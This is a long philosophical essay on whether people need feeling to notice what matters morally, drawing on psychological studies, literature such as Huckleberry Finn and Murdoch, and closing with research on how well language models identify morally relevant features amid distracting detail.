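Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, agrees with Firestone and Scholl about the words and extends their criticism to Vance and Werner's other evidence. In her main example, researchers showed people faces with neutral expressions, paired with captions such as "threw a chair at his classmate" or "passed a man on the street". They then removed the captions and showed a different image to each eye, which makes people see one image at a time, alternating between the two. Faces that had come with reports of bad behaviour stayed in view longer than the others.

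Vance and Werner take this to show that attention is sensitive to wrongdoing. Toribio thinks the cause is negativity bias, the tendency to attend to and remember bad news of any sort, and she regards this bias as a matter of memory more than vision. She says she knows of no experiment that has repeated the procedure with negative non-social information. But the original researchers, in a summary that Vance and Werner quote, say that faces paired with bad behaviour also outlasted those paired with good or bad non-social information. A general bias towards bad news would not explain that, although a special interest in bad behaviour might still work through memory.

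Toribio is right that the evidence does not isolate perception. A red traffic light stands out to a witness of an accident because she has learned what it means. This is a good objection to calling the whole process perceptual, but it doesn't affect step 3. If John fails to think of the woman's discomfort, he cannot deliberate about it, whether the failure lies in his vision or his memory.

Toribio's question about what drives attention poses a harder problem for the guidance claim. She answers it with an idea from the philosopher Jessie Munton, who explains some kinds of prejudice by a person's "salience structure", the order in which pieces of information become available to them. The girl who never noticed that the maid was tired might have such a structure. When she thinks of the maid, she thinks first of a job to be done, and last or not at all of the fact that the maid has been standing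 all day. Toribio suggests that a good person's information is instead organised around what matters morally.

Feeling may help to build such a structure, but so may instruction, repetition or a job that requires people to look for certain things. A lifeguard learns to scan the water for swimmers who have gone quiet, and can do it even when she is bored. Toribio describes a way of noticing that could work without feeling, which counts against the necessity claim, though she does not show that feeling never guides attention.

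### Tolstoy at the guillotine

Hutton has a different objection to attentional moral perception. Someone who attends closely to a wince learns that a person is in pain, but not yet that anyone acted wrongly. Hutton argues that no amount of attention to non-moral facts gives her moral knowledge unless something else makes her aware of their moral significance. Many relevant facts are also invisible. For example, a listener needs to know the history of a politician's remark to recognise it as a coded appeal to racists.

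Hutton also thinks that attention cannot explain moral conversion, in which an experience leads someone to a belief that contradicts her existing moral beliefs. His example comes from Leo Tolstoy's *A Confession*. The young Tolstoy believed in progress and thought it sometimes justified executions. Then he watched one in Paris and heard the severed head drop into the box. He concluded that no theory of progress could justify what he had seen. As Hutton points out, Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads and that falling heads make a noise. If Tolstoy had merely attended to those facts, he could have gone on thinking the execution was a regrettable means to a good end.

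Hutton's explanation is that Tolstoy's horror presented the execution to him as wrong. On this view, emotions present things as being a certain way. When someone is angry at a remark, it seems to her to be an offence, and this gives her some reason to believe that it is one. She may later discover that she misheard, but Hutton thinks that people who stay alert to such signs of error can still gain moral knowledge from their emotions.

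Hutton's account of Tolstoy is attractive, but there is another. Tolstoy may have believed since childhood that it was wrong to kill a helpless man, and his theory of progress may have kept him from thinking about it. The sight of the guillotine could have reminded him of the older belief, and he found he could not give it up. In that case, attention and memory would explain more of his response than Hutton allows. Hutton could reply that something must explain why Tolstoy kept the older belief over the theory. Horror is the obvious explanation, though it might have given the belief force without giving Tolstoy any new insight.

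Hutton's objection succeeds against Vance and Werner's claim that tuned attention can do everything philosophers have wanted from moral perception. The objection gives the awareness claim some support but does not establish it. Kant would agree that attending to facts is not enough for moral knowledge, and would say that reason supplies the rest.

Hutton also defends the guidance claim. He argues that emotions capture attention and hold it on their object while a person takes in more about it. For example, someone who feels uneasy at seeing a burnt forest may look longer, see how many animals have died, and become deeply sad. Someone who starts to get angry at an insult may look again, notice that the speaker is smiling, and calm down. Hutton concludes that attentional moral perception is largely an effect of emotion.

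But something has to trigger the emotion. Hutton says in a note that the initial reaction presumably depends on some monitoring of the surroundings that happens before attention. If so, something registers with a person before she feels anything about it. A defender of the necessity claim could answer that registering a thing isn't yet noticing it, and that without the feeling she wouldn't have gone on to notice it. The best way to test this is to study people whose feelings are unusual.

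### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, a lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. If people need feeling to recognise what matters morally, those with psychopathy should have trouble recognising it.

An influential study seemed to show that noticing what matters does require feeling. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair compared ten men with psychopathy to ten without it, all patients in British secure hospitals. He told them short stories about schoolchildren who broke either moral rules, such as by hitting another child, or conventions, such as by talking in class. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually say that talking would be fine with permission but hitting would not. The men with psychopathy did not draw this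 distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair had predicted that the patients would treat moral rules as conventions, but they treated conventions like moral rules, saying that talking in class would be wrong even if it were allowed. One explanation, which Blair himself suggested, is that they hoped to be released and condemned everything in order to look reformed.

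In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort sixteen acts into moral and conventional violations. They told the prisoners in advance that there were eight of each, so a prisoner could no longer improve his score by calling everything morally wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did.

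The later study is better evidence about whether people with psychopathy can tell moral violations from other violations, because it had many more participants and removed the incentive to exaggerate. A review of many studies by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?*, also found only weak correlations, below 0.2, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. But a prisoner can sort the acts correctly if he knows what other people condemn, just as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids without believing it is wrong to eat them. The test therefore cannot show whether he is aware that the acts matter or only that people say they do.

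The two studies also don't test noticing, because the researchers described every act to the participants. Studies of where people look are more relevant. Vance and Werner cite several in which people with psychopathic traits looked less at other people's eyes than comparison groups did. Two of these also found that they were worse at recognising emotions. Incarcerated offenders with psychopathy looked less at the eyes whatever emotion the face expressed, and did so in live conversation as well as on a screen.

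The guidance claim predicts this, but people might instead feel less for others because they look at them less. Mark Dadds and colleagues (2006), in *Attention to the eyes and fear-recognition deficits in child psychopathy*, found that young people with callous traits were poor at recognising fear in faces. When the researchers told them to look at the eyes, the difficulty temporarily disappeared. An instruction had done for them what feeling does for other people, which is hard to reconcile with the necessity claim. But recognising fear is not the same as caring about it, as the pickpocket on the train shows. These young people may have been unaware that another person's fear gave them any reason to act.

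### Conscience and autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett uses autism to argue that moral concern can depend more on reason than on empathy. She observes that philosophers often blame the psychopath's indifference on a lack of empathy. But many autistic people also find it hard to work out what others think and feel, and some of them are exceptionally conscientious. They worry about treating people fairly and try to find principles for doing so. If both groups have difficulty with empathy but differ in moral concern, she argues, empathy cannot be essential to that concern. She thinks the essential thing is a concern to act for good reasons, which she calls reverence for reason and associates with Kant.

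Victoria McGeer replied in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008) that such a concern is itself emotional. She suggests that many autistic people feel a strong need for order in a world they find confusing, and that their devotion to moral rules grows out of this need. If she is right, Kennett has shown that people can be moral without one kind of feeling, but hasn't shown that they can be moral without any. McGeer's reply is persuasive, since anyone who worries about being unfair feels something, but it leaves open whether that feeling comes before the thought of fairness or results from it.

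A more basic problem is that "empathy" covers several things. Working out that a friend is sad differs from being moved by her sadness, and someone who has trouble with the first may have none with the second. Blair reported in 1999 that autistic children showed bodily reactions to pictures of people in distress. He had earlier found that autistic children could distinguish moral rules from conventions. Conscientious autistic people may therefore act from concern for others, which would explain their conduct without appealing to any special reverence for reason.

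Researchers now have other reasons to avoid describing autism as a lack of empathy. Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Investigating alexithymia in autism* that about half of autistic people and about one in twenty others have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying their own feelings. In a 2010 brain-imaging study, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that responses to another person's pain varied with alexithymia and not with autism. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in a 2012 article that misunderstanding runs in both directions, since non-autistic people often misread autistic people too. He called this the "double empathy problem".

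An eye-tracking study that Vance and Werner describe adds to the case for caution. Researchers showed autistic and non-autistic participants pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet. On average, autistic participants justified their choices less well and made fewer choices that the test counted as socially adaptive. But in both groups, people who looked more at the faces gave better justifications, and those who looked at a face sooner made more of the choices counted as adaptive. The researchers concluded that how people looked at faces could account for the difference in choices, but not for the whole difference in justifications. So participants may have chosen differently because they took in different information rather than because they cared less.

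Kennett's argument therefore doesn't show that reason can replace feeling, but it does show that people can discover what matters without sympathy drawing their attention to it. Suppose an autistic manager can't tell from people's faces that a new rota has upset them. He thinks it would be unfair to ignore their difficulties, so he asks everyone about theirs. He learns that one of them can no longer collect her son from school, which a colleague who is good at reading faces might never have discovered. His concern for fairness may well involve feeling, but he learned of her problem by asking, not because sympathy drew his attention to her expression.

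### What follows for Aristotle and Kant

Followers of Aristotle can keep the guidance claim in a moderate form. Emotions hold people's attention on what provokes them, and people who are less moved by others tend to look at them less. This is enough to explain why Joan, who enjoys helping people, would usually notice more than John. Aristotelians can also defend the awareness claim, which fits Aristotle's view of pleasure as a perception of the good, although the evidence for it consists mostly of cases like Tolstoy's that have other explanations. They should give up the necessity claim. Aristotle doesn't need it, because he can hold that the good person notices what matters reliably and responds to it gladly while accepting that other people can sometimes notice it too. They would then have to weaken step 4 of the argument to say that right action may depend on feeling for most people most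 of the time, but not in every case.

Kantians can point out that questions, principles and instructions also direct attention, sometimes to things sympathy would have missed. The prisoners who could identify moral wrongs also fit Kant's view. If they knew an act was wrong and it made no difference to them, they could tell what their duty was but lacked something like what Kant calls moral feeling, the susceptibility to being moved by duty.

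Kantians still have to explain what prompts a person to ask the question. They may say that respect for the moral law does, as in the case of the conscientious manager. McGeer would say that his respect comes from an older need for order. Kant would count that need as an inclination, even if it produced orderly conduct. No experiment has yet shown whether Kant or McGeer describes the manager correctly.

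## Can reasoning correct what attention misses?

The conscientious manager learned about his colleague's difficulty by asking, because he thought it would be unfair not to ask. His reasoning led him to a fact that his attention had missed. Yet according to step 5 of the argument from noticing, reasoning alone cannot secure right action. Whether this is true depends on what "alone" excludes.

If it excludes all information about the situation, step 5 is true but trivial. Nobody could work out that a woman on a particular train needs a seat without knowing anything about the situation, and Kant never suggested otherwise. If it excludes only feeling, step 5 means that someone who knew the facts but felt nothing could not be relied on to act well. Defenders of reasoning usually accept that people notice and feel things as they ordinarily do, and claim only that reasoning can check the results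 and correct them where they are wrong or incomplete.

### Helping a thief

Barbara Herman gives an example of such a check in a 1981 essay on the motive of duty. Late at night, a man stealing a work of art is struggling with his heavy load at the back door of the Museum of Fine Arts. A sympathetic passer-by sees him and wants to help, as he would want to help anyone in difficulty.

According to course notes from Pomona College, Herman thinks the passer-by's sympathy gives him an interest in the man's struggle but not in whether helping him is right. The motive of duty would supply the missing interest by acting as a "limiting condition" on his other motives. It prompts him to ask whether what he wants to do would be wrong, and if not, he can help out of sympathy. Herman compares it with a wish to be economical, which may stop someone from buying the flashy car she has fallen for. Unlike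 economy, duty can also move a person to do something she had no wish to do.

The notes contain two objections. The first is that David Hume would say a properly sympathetic person also feels for the people who lose by the theft. This is true, but those people aren't at the back door, so the passer-by has to think of them. Herman's question is one way to make him do so. The second objection is that a sense of duty can mislead people too. Someone might feel obliged to send so much food to a famine that he ruins the local farmers. A student in the class replied that people who badly want to do right will at least try harder to find out what is right.

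This reply shows how a check can affect attention. When the passer-by asks himself whether helping would be wrong, he may look again and wonder why the man is using the back door at midnight. But he wonders only because the hour and the door already struck him as odd. If he had noticed only a man with a heavy load, he would have concluded there is no harm in helping people carry things. His check would have failed for the same reason Kant's test fails when a maxim leaves something out.

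Sympathy can also misdirect help when no one is committing a crime. Loewenstein and Small recall that Americans rushed to give blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although hospitals needed no more than usual, and a large surplus went to waste. A donor who had first asked whether hospitals needed her blood might have waited a month and done more good.

### What deliberation did to donations

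If reasoning can stop people from helping a thief, it might also stop them from helping someone who deserves it. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) looked for this in donations to charity. Earlier studies had found that people give more to one particular person in trouble than to large numbers of people described by statistics, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

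In the first experiment, the researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each to complete a survey, then gave them a letter inviting donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others gave figures about food shortages in several African countries. Half the participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. In another experiment, 165 people either did arithmetic or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby", before getting the letter. The table shows the average donation in dollars.

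| Before the letter | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | 2.34 | 1.45 |
| Arithmetic | 1.19 | 1.54 |

After the lesson or the arithmetic, people gave about half as much to Rokia but hardly any more to the statistical victims. In a third experiment, with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 when they read Rokia's letter alone and $1.43 when the statistics were added. The researchers also reworded the lesson, in case "more to identifiable victims" had sounded like a hint that people were giving too much, but the wording made no detectable difference.

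Taken at face value, these results count against the hope that reasoning will make up for the limits of attention. Thinking made the donors more consistent, but only because they gave less to the child they had noticed. Small and colleagues do not conclude that thinking always has this effect. They cite an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2002) in which people decided whether patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. Liberals gave less help to patients they blamed for catching the disease than to the others when they were under extra mental load, but not when they were free to think. They seem to have used reasoning to overcome an ungenerous first reaction.

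Later studies have not found the effect that the lesson was meant to correct. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated and extended the research on Rokia. Identifying the victim accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in donations in the original experiment but none in the replication, where the top of the plausible range was 0.3 per cent. FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness* lists no other attempt to repeat that experiment. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans, who were no more willing to contribute for a single identified victim than for a single unidentified one.

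If donors do not favour Rokia in the first place, a lesson cannot remove the favouritism. So these experiments are poor evidence that thinking makes people either callous or fair. They do illustrate the difference between rejecting an action and thinking of one, which does not depend on the results. When I ask whether an action I have in mind would be wrong, I may drop it, as the passer-by should, but the question does not put a new action into my mind. John, sitting comfortably on the train, has no bad idea to drop, so asking it would not give him the good idea he needs.

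### Huckleberry Finn

Reasoning could have corrected the passer-by's sympathy, but Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses a case in which the sympathy is right and the reasoning is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from Missouri in the time of slavery, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach a place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him for helping to take Miss Watson's property. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, cannot get the words out, and says the man is white. He thinks he has been too weak to do the right thing.

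Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Miss Watson never did Huck any harm, and Jim is planning to steal his own children from a man Huck doesn't know. Huck has no argument for protecting him. But when Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he ever had, Huck loses his eagerness and paddles more slowly, and when Jim then praises him for keeping his promise, he just feels sick. Bennett calls this sort of fellow-feeling "sympathy" and says it contains no judgement about what anyone ought to do.

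Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck has learned something on the raft. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, quotes her as saying that Huck "constantly perceives data (never deliberated upon)" which add up to the message that Jim is a person like him. On her view, Huck protects Jim for the reason that makes it right to protect him, though he doesn't realize this. Her reading is more useful than Bennett's to a defender of step 5 because it credits Huck with noticing a fact that his principles deny, rather than just with fortunate feelings.

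Clarke objects that neither view fits the end of the book. By then Jim is a prisoner in a cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily let him out, but Tom prefers to stage an elaborate escape that takes three weeks, like the ones in adventure novels. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck makes some practical objections but is delighted with the candlestick. He has also shown no sympathy for Jim's wife and children, though he did feel some for their owner. Clarke thinks Huck's sympathies follow his bad principles too closely to correct them.

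Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, sets the last chapters aside because Twain seems to have stopped portraying Huck's mind with any care, and instead disputes what happens in the canoe. When Twain read the episode to audiences on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell" whether he was doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck is torn between two moral views without having settled on either. He also doubts that anyone can separate sympathy from moral belief as cleanly as Bennett does. In general we believe what we see, and Holton thinks that someone who sympathises with a person will likewise tend to believe that the person deserves help. His reading explains the canoe episode well, but he has to account for Huck's saying soon afterwards that he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that Huck means only that he did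 wrong by the standards of his conscience.

On any of these readings, Huck's feeling for Jim leads him to do better than his principles would have. But what he notices about Jim does not change his view of slavery. Later in the book he hears Jim grieving for his family and decides that Jim must care for them as much as white people care for theirs. He could have inferred that nobody should own Jim's children, but he never does, although Clarke shows that Huck knows what abolitionists are. At the end he explains Jim's courage by deciding that Jim is "white inside", which lets him make an exception for his friend without questioning slavery. Huck learned a true premise by paying attention, but he also needed to reason from it.

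Clarke reads the novel as showing the importance of conscious deliberation, which Huck gives up after meeting the slave hunters, when he resolves to do whatever is handiest. Bennett thinks Huck should have kept his principles and revised them. Principles help people through periods of anger or meanness, when their sympathies are weak. Sympathies can also make a bad principle impossible to keep. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier. After seeing men die, he could no longer believe that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

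### Starting without a cue

In each of these cases, something prompted or could have prompted a second thought. The passer-by could see that he was at the back door of a museum, the researchers told the donors about their habits, and Huck heard Jim's voice across the water. John has no such prompt, because he has not noticed the woman's discomfort.

John may still have a general reason to doubt himself. Bennett says he is sure that some of his beliefs are false, though he can't identify which, so he ought to remain open to correction. John could reason the same way about his attention. He has seen other people overlook things in front of them, and he has no grounds for thinking he is an exception. This gives him a reason to take precautions, even though it won't tell him whom he is overlooking.

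Such precautions fall between relying on attention and correcting it afterwards, because people use reasoning to decide in advance where their attention will go. John could make it a standing aim to be useful to people he meets, or get into the habit of asking who else a decision affects. He could also follow Kant's advice and seek out places he would rather avoid. A Kantian can regard all this as part of doing one's duty. *Duty and Deontology* (Herman 2024) questions the idea that an agent faces a set of alternatives, picks the one that duty requires and is then finished until the next set arises. If duty also applies between choices, John can do or neglect his duty before he boards the train.

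Precautions are especially important against implicit bias, in which associations a person may not endorse, or even know about, affect how she treats others. DesAutels complained in 2012 that moral philosophers had said little about how to compensate for it. Resolving to judge people on their merits is not enough, because the bias can affect what seems to be a merit. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated. Participants tended to think a quality mattered more when a man had it. When they had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, they no longer discriminated.

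Those who discriminated did reason from criteria, but they chose the criteria after seeing whom these would favour. Thinking about the same question earlier made the difference. Attempts to remove the underlying associations have been less successful. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (2016), Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief methods. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect hours or days later. It may therefore be easier to work around a bias than to get rid of it. Working around it has a drawback too, since a teacher who marks essays without seeing the names can't make allowances for a boy whose father died last week.

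Directing attention may also help produce sympathy. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* concludes that attention is one of the ingredients of sympathy. In step 3 of the argument, feelings shaped attention, but attention apparently shapes feelings too. If John looks up at every stop because he has resolved to, he may begin to feel for the people he sees, and after that he may not need the resolution.

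The weakness of the middle way is that people can take precautions only against failures they know about. If John resolves to check who is standing, he will notice the woman with the bags but perhaps not the man asleep beside him who is about to miss his stop. Uhlmann and Cohen knew to withhold the applicant's sex because others had noticed that employers passed over women.

### Looking again

Some people find a cue to look again in what they know about themselves. The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch gives an example in her essay "The Idea of Perfection" (1964). A mother thinks her son has married beneath him, and finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but vulgar, undignified and tiresomely young for her age. She is too well brought up to let this show, and Murdoch adds that the young woman may since have emigrated or died, so that nothing in their dealings can change. But the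 mother tells herself that she is conventional, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as simple and spontaneous rather than vulgar and undignified.

Murdoch calls what the mother does "attention", a term she takes from the French philosopher Simone Weil for a just and loving way of looking at a particular person. For Murdoch, most of moral life consists of looking at things well or badly, and how people see a situation has largely settled their choice by the time they make it. She meant the example to criticise philosophers who located morality in outward choices, since the mother has done something morally important without changing her behaviour.

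The mother-in-law's change begins with reasoning. Jealous people tend to think badly of their rivals, she is jealous, and so her opinion of her daughter-in-law may be unfair. Because the premises are all about herself, the argument gives her grounds to doubt her opinion but none to adopt a kinder one, since a jealous woman may be right about her rival. To find out, she has to go back over what she remembers, such as the way the girl laughed at dinner, and be willing to see it differently. She comes to see the laugh as spontaneous without deducing this from anything.

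Reasoning can help again once she has her new opinion, because that might be wrong too. She may only want to believe that her son chose well. She can ask whether she would call the same laugh spontaneous in a girl she had no wish to like, or whether her kinder description explains why the girl keeps interrupting people. Her change therefore involves both reasoning and attention, and neither could replace the other. But it also depends on her noticing her own jealousy, which a more complacent woman might never do.

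The role of feeling is harder to settle. In *Emotion, Perception, and Virtue*, Rice (2000) reads Murdoch as accepting emotions that result from seeing accurately and regarding all others as interference. Rice prefers Aristotle's view that trained emotions help people pay attention. The mother-in-law example gives each view some support. Jealousy distorted how she saw her daughter-in-law, as Murdoch would expect. But the young woman was on the other side of the world and nobody was going to find out what the mother-in-law thought of her, so it is hard to see why she would have looked again if she had not cared about being fair.

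### Noticing need and exploiting it

Suppose a fraudster telephones an elderly man and works out within a minute that he has lost his wife, is confused about his bills and longs for company. The man's children took months to realise this. The fraudster asks about the wife, remembers her birthday, and after a few weeks has taken the man's savings. The fraudster is excellent both at noticing need and at reasoning about how to use what he notices.

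*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes the "psychopath" of philosophical folklore, who cannot perceive moral considerations as such and is numb to their force. This figure may have little in common with anyone who has a psychiatric diagnosis. The fraudster need not be so limited. He knows that decent people respond to loneliness with kindness, because he is imitating them, but he doesn't care.

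A follower of McDowell could say that the fraudster does miss something, since a kind person would see the man's loneliness *as* a reason to help him. On this view, anyone who truly noticed the need would respond to it. This is a legitimate use of the word "notice", but noticing is then enough for good action only because it includes concern. If noticing means just picking out the relevant facts, the fraudster does it better than most people, so it is not enough. Weakness of will is a more familiar reason why noticing the facts isn't enough.

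Bad principles can also cancel the effect of what a person notices. Bennett portrays Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as a man who felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it, but Holton shows that this is a mistake. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler said that Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood, and he called it a crime to worry about the others. He knew in detail what his orders did to people, but this did not restrain him, because under his principles their suffering did not count.

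### The version of step 5 that survives

The fraudster and Himmler show that well-informed reasoning is not enough without concern for other people. If such concern is a feeling, this supports step 5 when "alone" means "without feeling". Kant would say that this concern need not be an inclination, but he too thought that people act on duty through moral feeling. So he and Aristotle disagree more about where the necessary feeling comes from than about whether human beings need one.

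The claim about checking needs more careful wording, because reasoning can correct attention. It can stop people from acting on misplaced sympathy, as in the museum case. It can also extend what they have noticed to new cases, as Huck could have done, and direct attention in advance, as the hiring procedure did. The strongest version of step 5 that fits these cases is that deliberation cannot make right action reliable unless something other than that deliberation brings the morally relevant features to the agent's notice. This could be a feeling, a habit, a procedure or another person.

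This claim applies even to someone who, like John, has the information in front of him, so it goes beyond the trivial claim that reasoning needs information. John's earlier reasoning may have given him the habit, but that reasoning needed material too, and the person best placed to supply it is often the one everybody else overlooks. The woman on the train, for example, has known about her aching arms since she got on, and she could ask John for his seat.

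## Artificial agents that must recognise what matters morally

The woman on the train can ask John for his seat because he is within earshot, but people affected by an AI agent often have no chance to ask it for anything. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as answering customers or booking travel. Most current agents run on a language model, which developers train first on huge amounts of text and then to follow instructions. Suppose a firm tells an agent to make next month's rota cheaper and gives it access to the staff emails. In one of three hundred messages, a warehouse worker mentions that she collects her son from school at half past three. The agent could move her to the late shift before she knows anyone is changing the rota.

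If someone described this case to the agent and asked whether the change was fair, the agent would very likely mention the boy. The firm could not infer from this that the boy would make any difference to the rota.

### What a test case gives away

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models use short written cases. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) list five ways such cases mark the morally relevant features in advance. Writers include only details whose moral importance is obvious, and leave out eye-catching details that are morally irrelevant. They use words such as "steal" and "save", which already suggest a verdict. They present the case as a dilemma that ends with a question. Readers also assume that a writer mentions each fact for a reason.

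Someone writing a test case based on the rota might describe a single mother whose boss is forcing her onto a late shift, leaving her son stranded at the school gates, and then ask whether this is wrong. The writer has already noticed what matters morally, as Joan did on the train. A model could still misjudge what the boy's situation requires, as Ruth did, but it would have no opportunity to overlook him.

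Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this help matters. They used six models that have all long since been replaced, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public answered questions about twelve cases from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a judgement and named any further information they wanted. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

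The researchers used these choices to calculate a coefficient for each model, with the human answers fixed at zero. A model with coefficient β has a 1/(1 + e^−β) chance of beating the human answer. A coefficient of 0 means an even chance, and Claude's 0.14 for identifying relevant features means a chance of about 53 per cent.

For the second experiment, the researchers adapted twelve new cases from unpublished stories about everyday life, removing morally loaded words and hiding the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people made the comparisons. The table gives the coefficients for identifying relevant features. A dash marks a difference from the human answers that was not statistically significant.

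| Source of answers | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not tested | – |

Claude's coefficient of −0.35 means that people preferred its answer about 41 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini also became worse than the human answers at weighting features. But no model did significantly worse than people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. The argument from noticing would lead us to expect this pattern, in which a system picks out the wrong things but reasons about them as well as before.

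The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in argument does little to help people notice what matters. But lay people also judged the answers, and they may not have valued what the philosophers added.

The experiments cannot show that irrelevant detail caused the models' decline. The new cases also lacked loaded words and could not have been in the models' training data, whereas the published ones may have been. Different people supplied the human answers in the two experiments, so a lower coefficient might partly reflect better human answers. Each experiment had only twelve cases, so one or two unusual ones could affect the results.

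### Judgements that shift with the mood of a text

Researchers can study distraction in a more controlled way by keeping the moral question the same and changing only the text before it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, emotionally coloured stories before moral questions in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* and found that irrelevant text can alter a model's judgement. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one might describe getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, which could reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties.

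In one set of questions, the model had to choose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured what share of the model's probability for the two actions went to the one that followed the moral rule. Unpleasant stories reduced this share by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, even though the right choice was clear.

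Most of that fall seems to have come from adding a story of any kind. Pleasant and neutral stories also made Llama choose worse, and unpleasant stories didn't lower the share by much more than 10 points compared with neutral ones in any model. In the other models, pleasant stories tended to have the opposite effect from unpleasant ones. Unpleasant stories also made the small models judge other people more harshly. Qwen3 4B became over 20 points more likely to call everyday actions wrong.

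The stories did not detectably change how GPT-4.1, a more capable model, judged other people's conduct, but unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases.

Shaw and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two of them. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering partly helped. In one such text, Qwen3 4B wrote that an untidy roommate in the story might have put "the user" in a bad mood. The model seems to have treated the question as being about what a person in that mood would probably do, rather than what they ought to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this from ordinary writing, in which people often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour.

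People are susceptible to irrelevant influences too, as the hurried seminary students showed. These results suggest that a model can pick up a bias from human writing similar to the distortions of mood that worried the Stoics, whether or not it feels anything.

### Testing for stability

Asking people to judge a model's answers is slow, and some people who take online surveys now get an AI to answer for them. Using one language model to judge another is quicker, but it assumes that the judge already has the ability being tested. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, avoid these problems by testing whether a model's answer stays the same when nothing morally relevant has changed, rather than whether the answer is right.

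Their test works as follows.

1. GPT-5.4 wrote several thousand short cases, from which the researchers selected 1,000. These cover fifty kinds or combinations of moral concern, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, in settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.
2. The researchers made noisy versions of each case. They added one of the emotional stories from the earlier study, irrelevant details, or a real but unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.
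3. Eight models listed every morally relevant feature they could identify in each version. Each model did this three times, and the researchers combined its lists.
4. A separate program converted the features into lists of 4,096 numbers, which the researchers used to compare the answers to the clean and noisy versions.

The conversion turns texts with similar meanings into lists of numbers that point in similar directions. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them, (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, "nobody can collect her son" should score high against "her child would be left alone after school" and lower against "the manager lied about the budget". For each feature in one answer, the researchers found the most similar feature in the other, and averaged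 these scores over all the features.

To have a baseline for interpreting a similarity score such as 0.8, the researchers took 500 pairs of unrelated cases and compared each model's answers within each pair. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. If a model's answers to the clean and noisy versions of a case were no more alike than its answers to unrelated cases, it would have shown no sign of tracking the same moral content.

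All eight models scored at least about 0.16 above their floors, with average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. To check that the measure could detect a failure, the researchers ran the test on a tiny model from 2024, which scored at or below the typical floor in several conditions.

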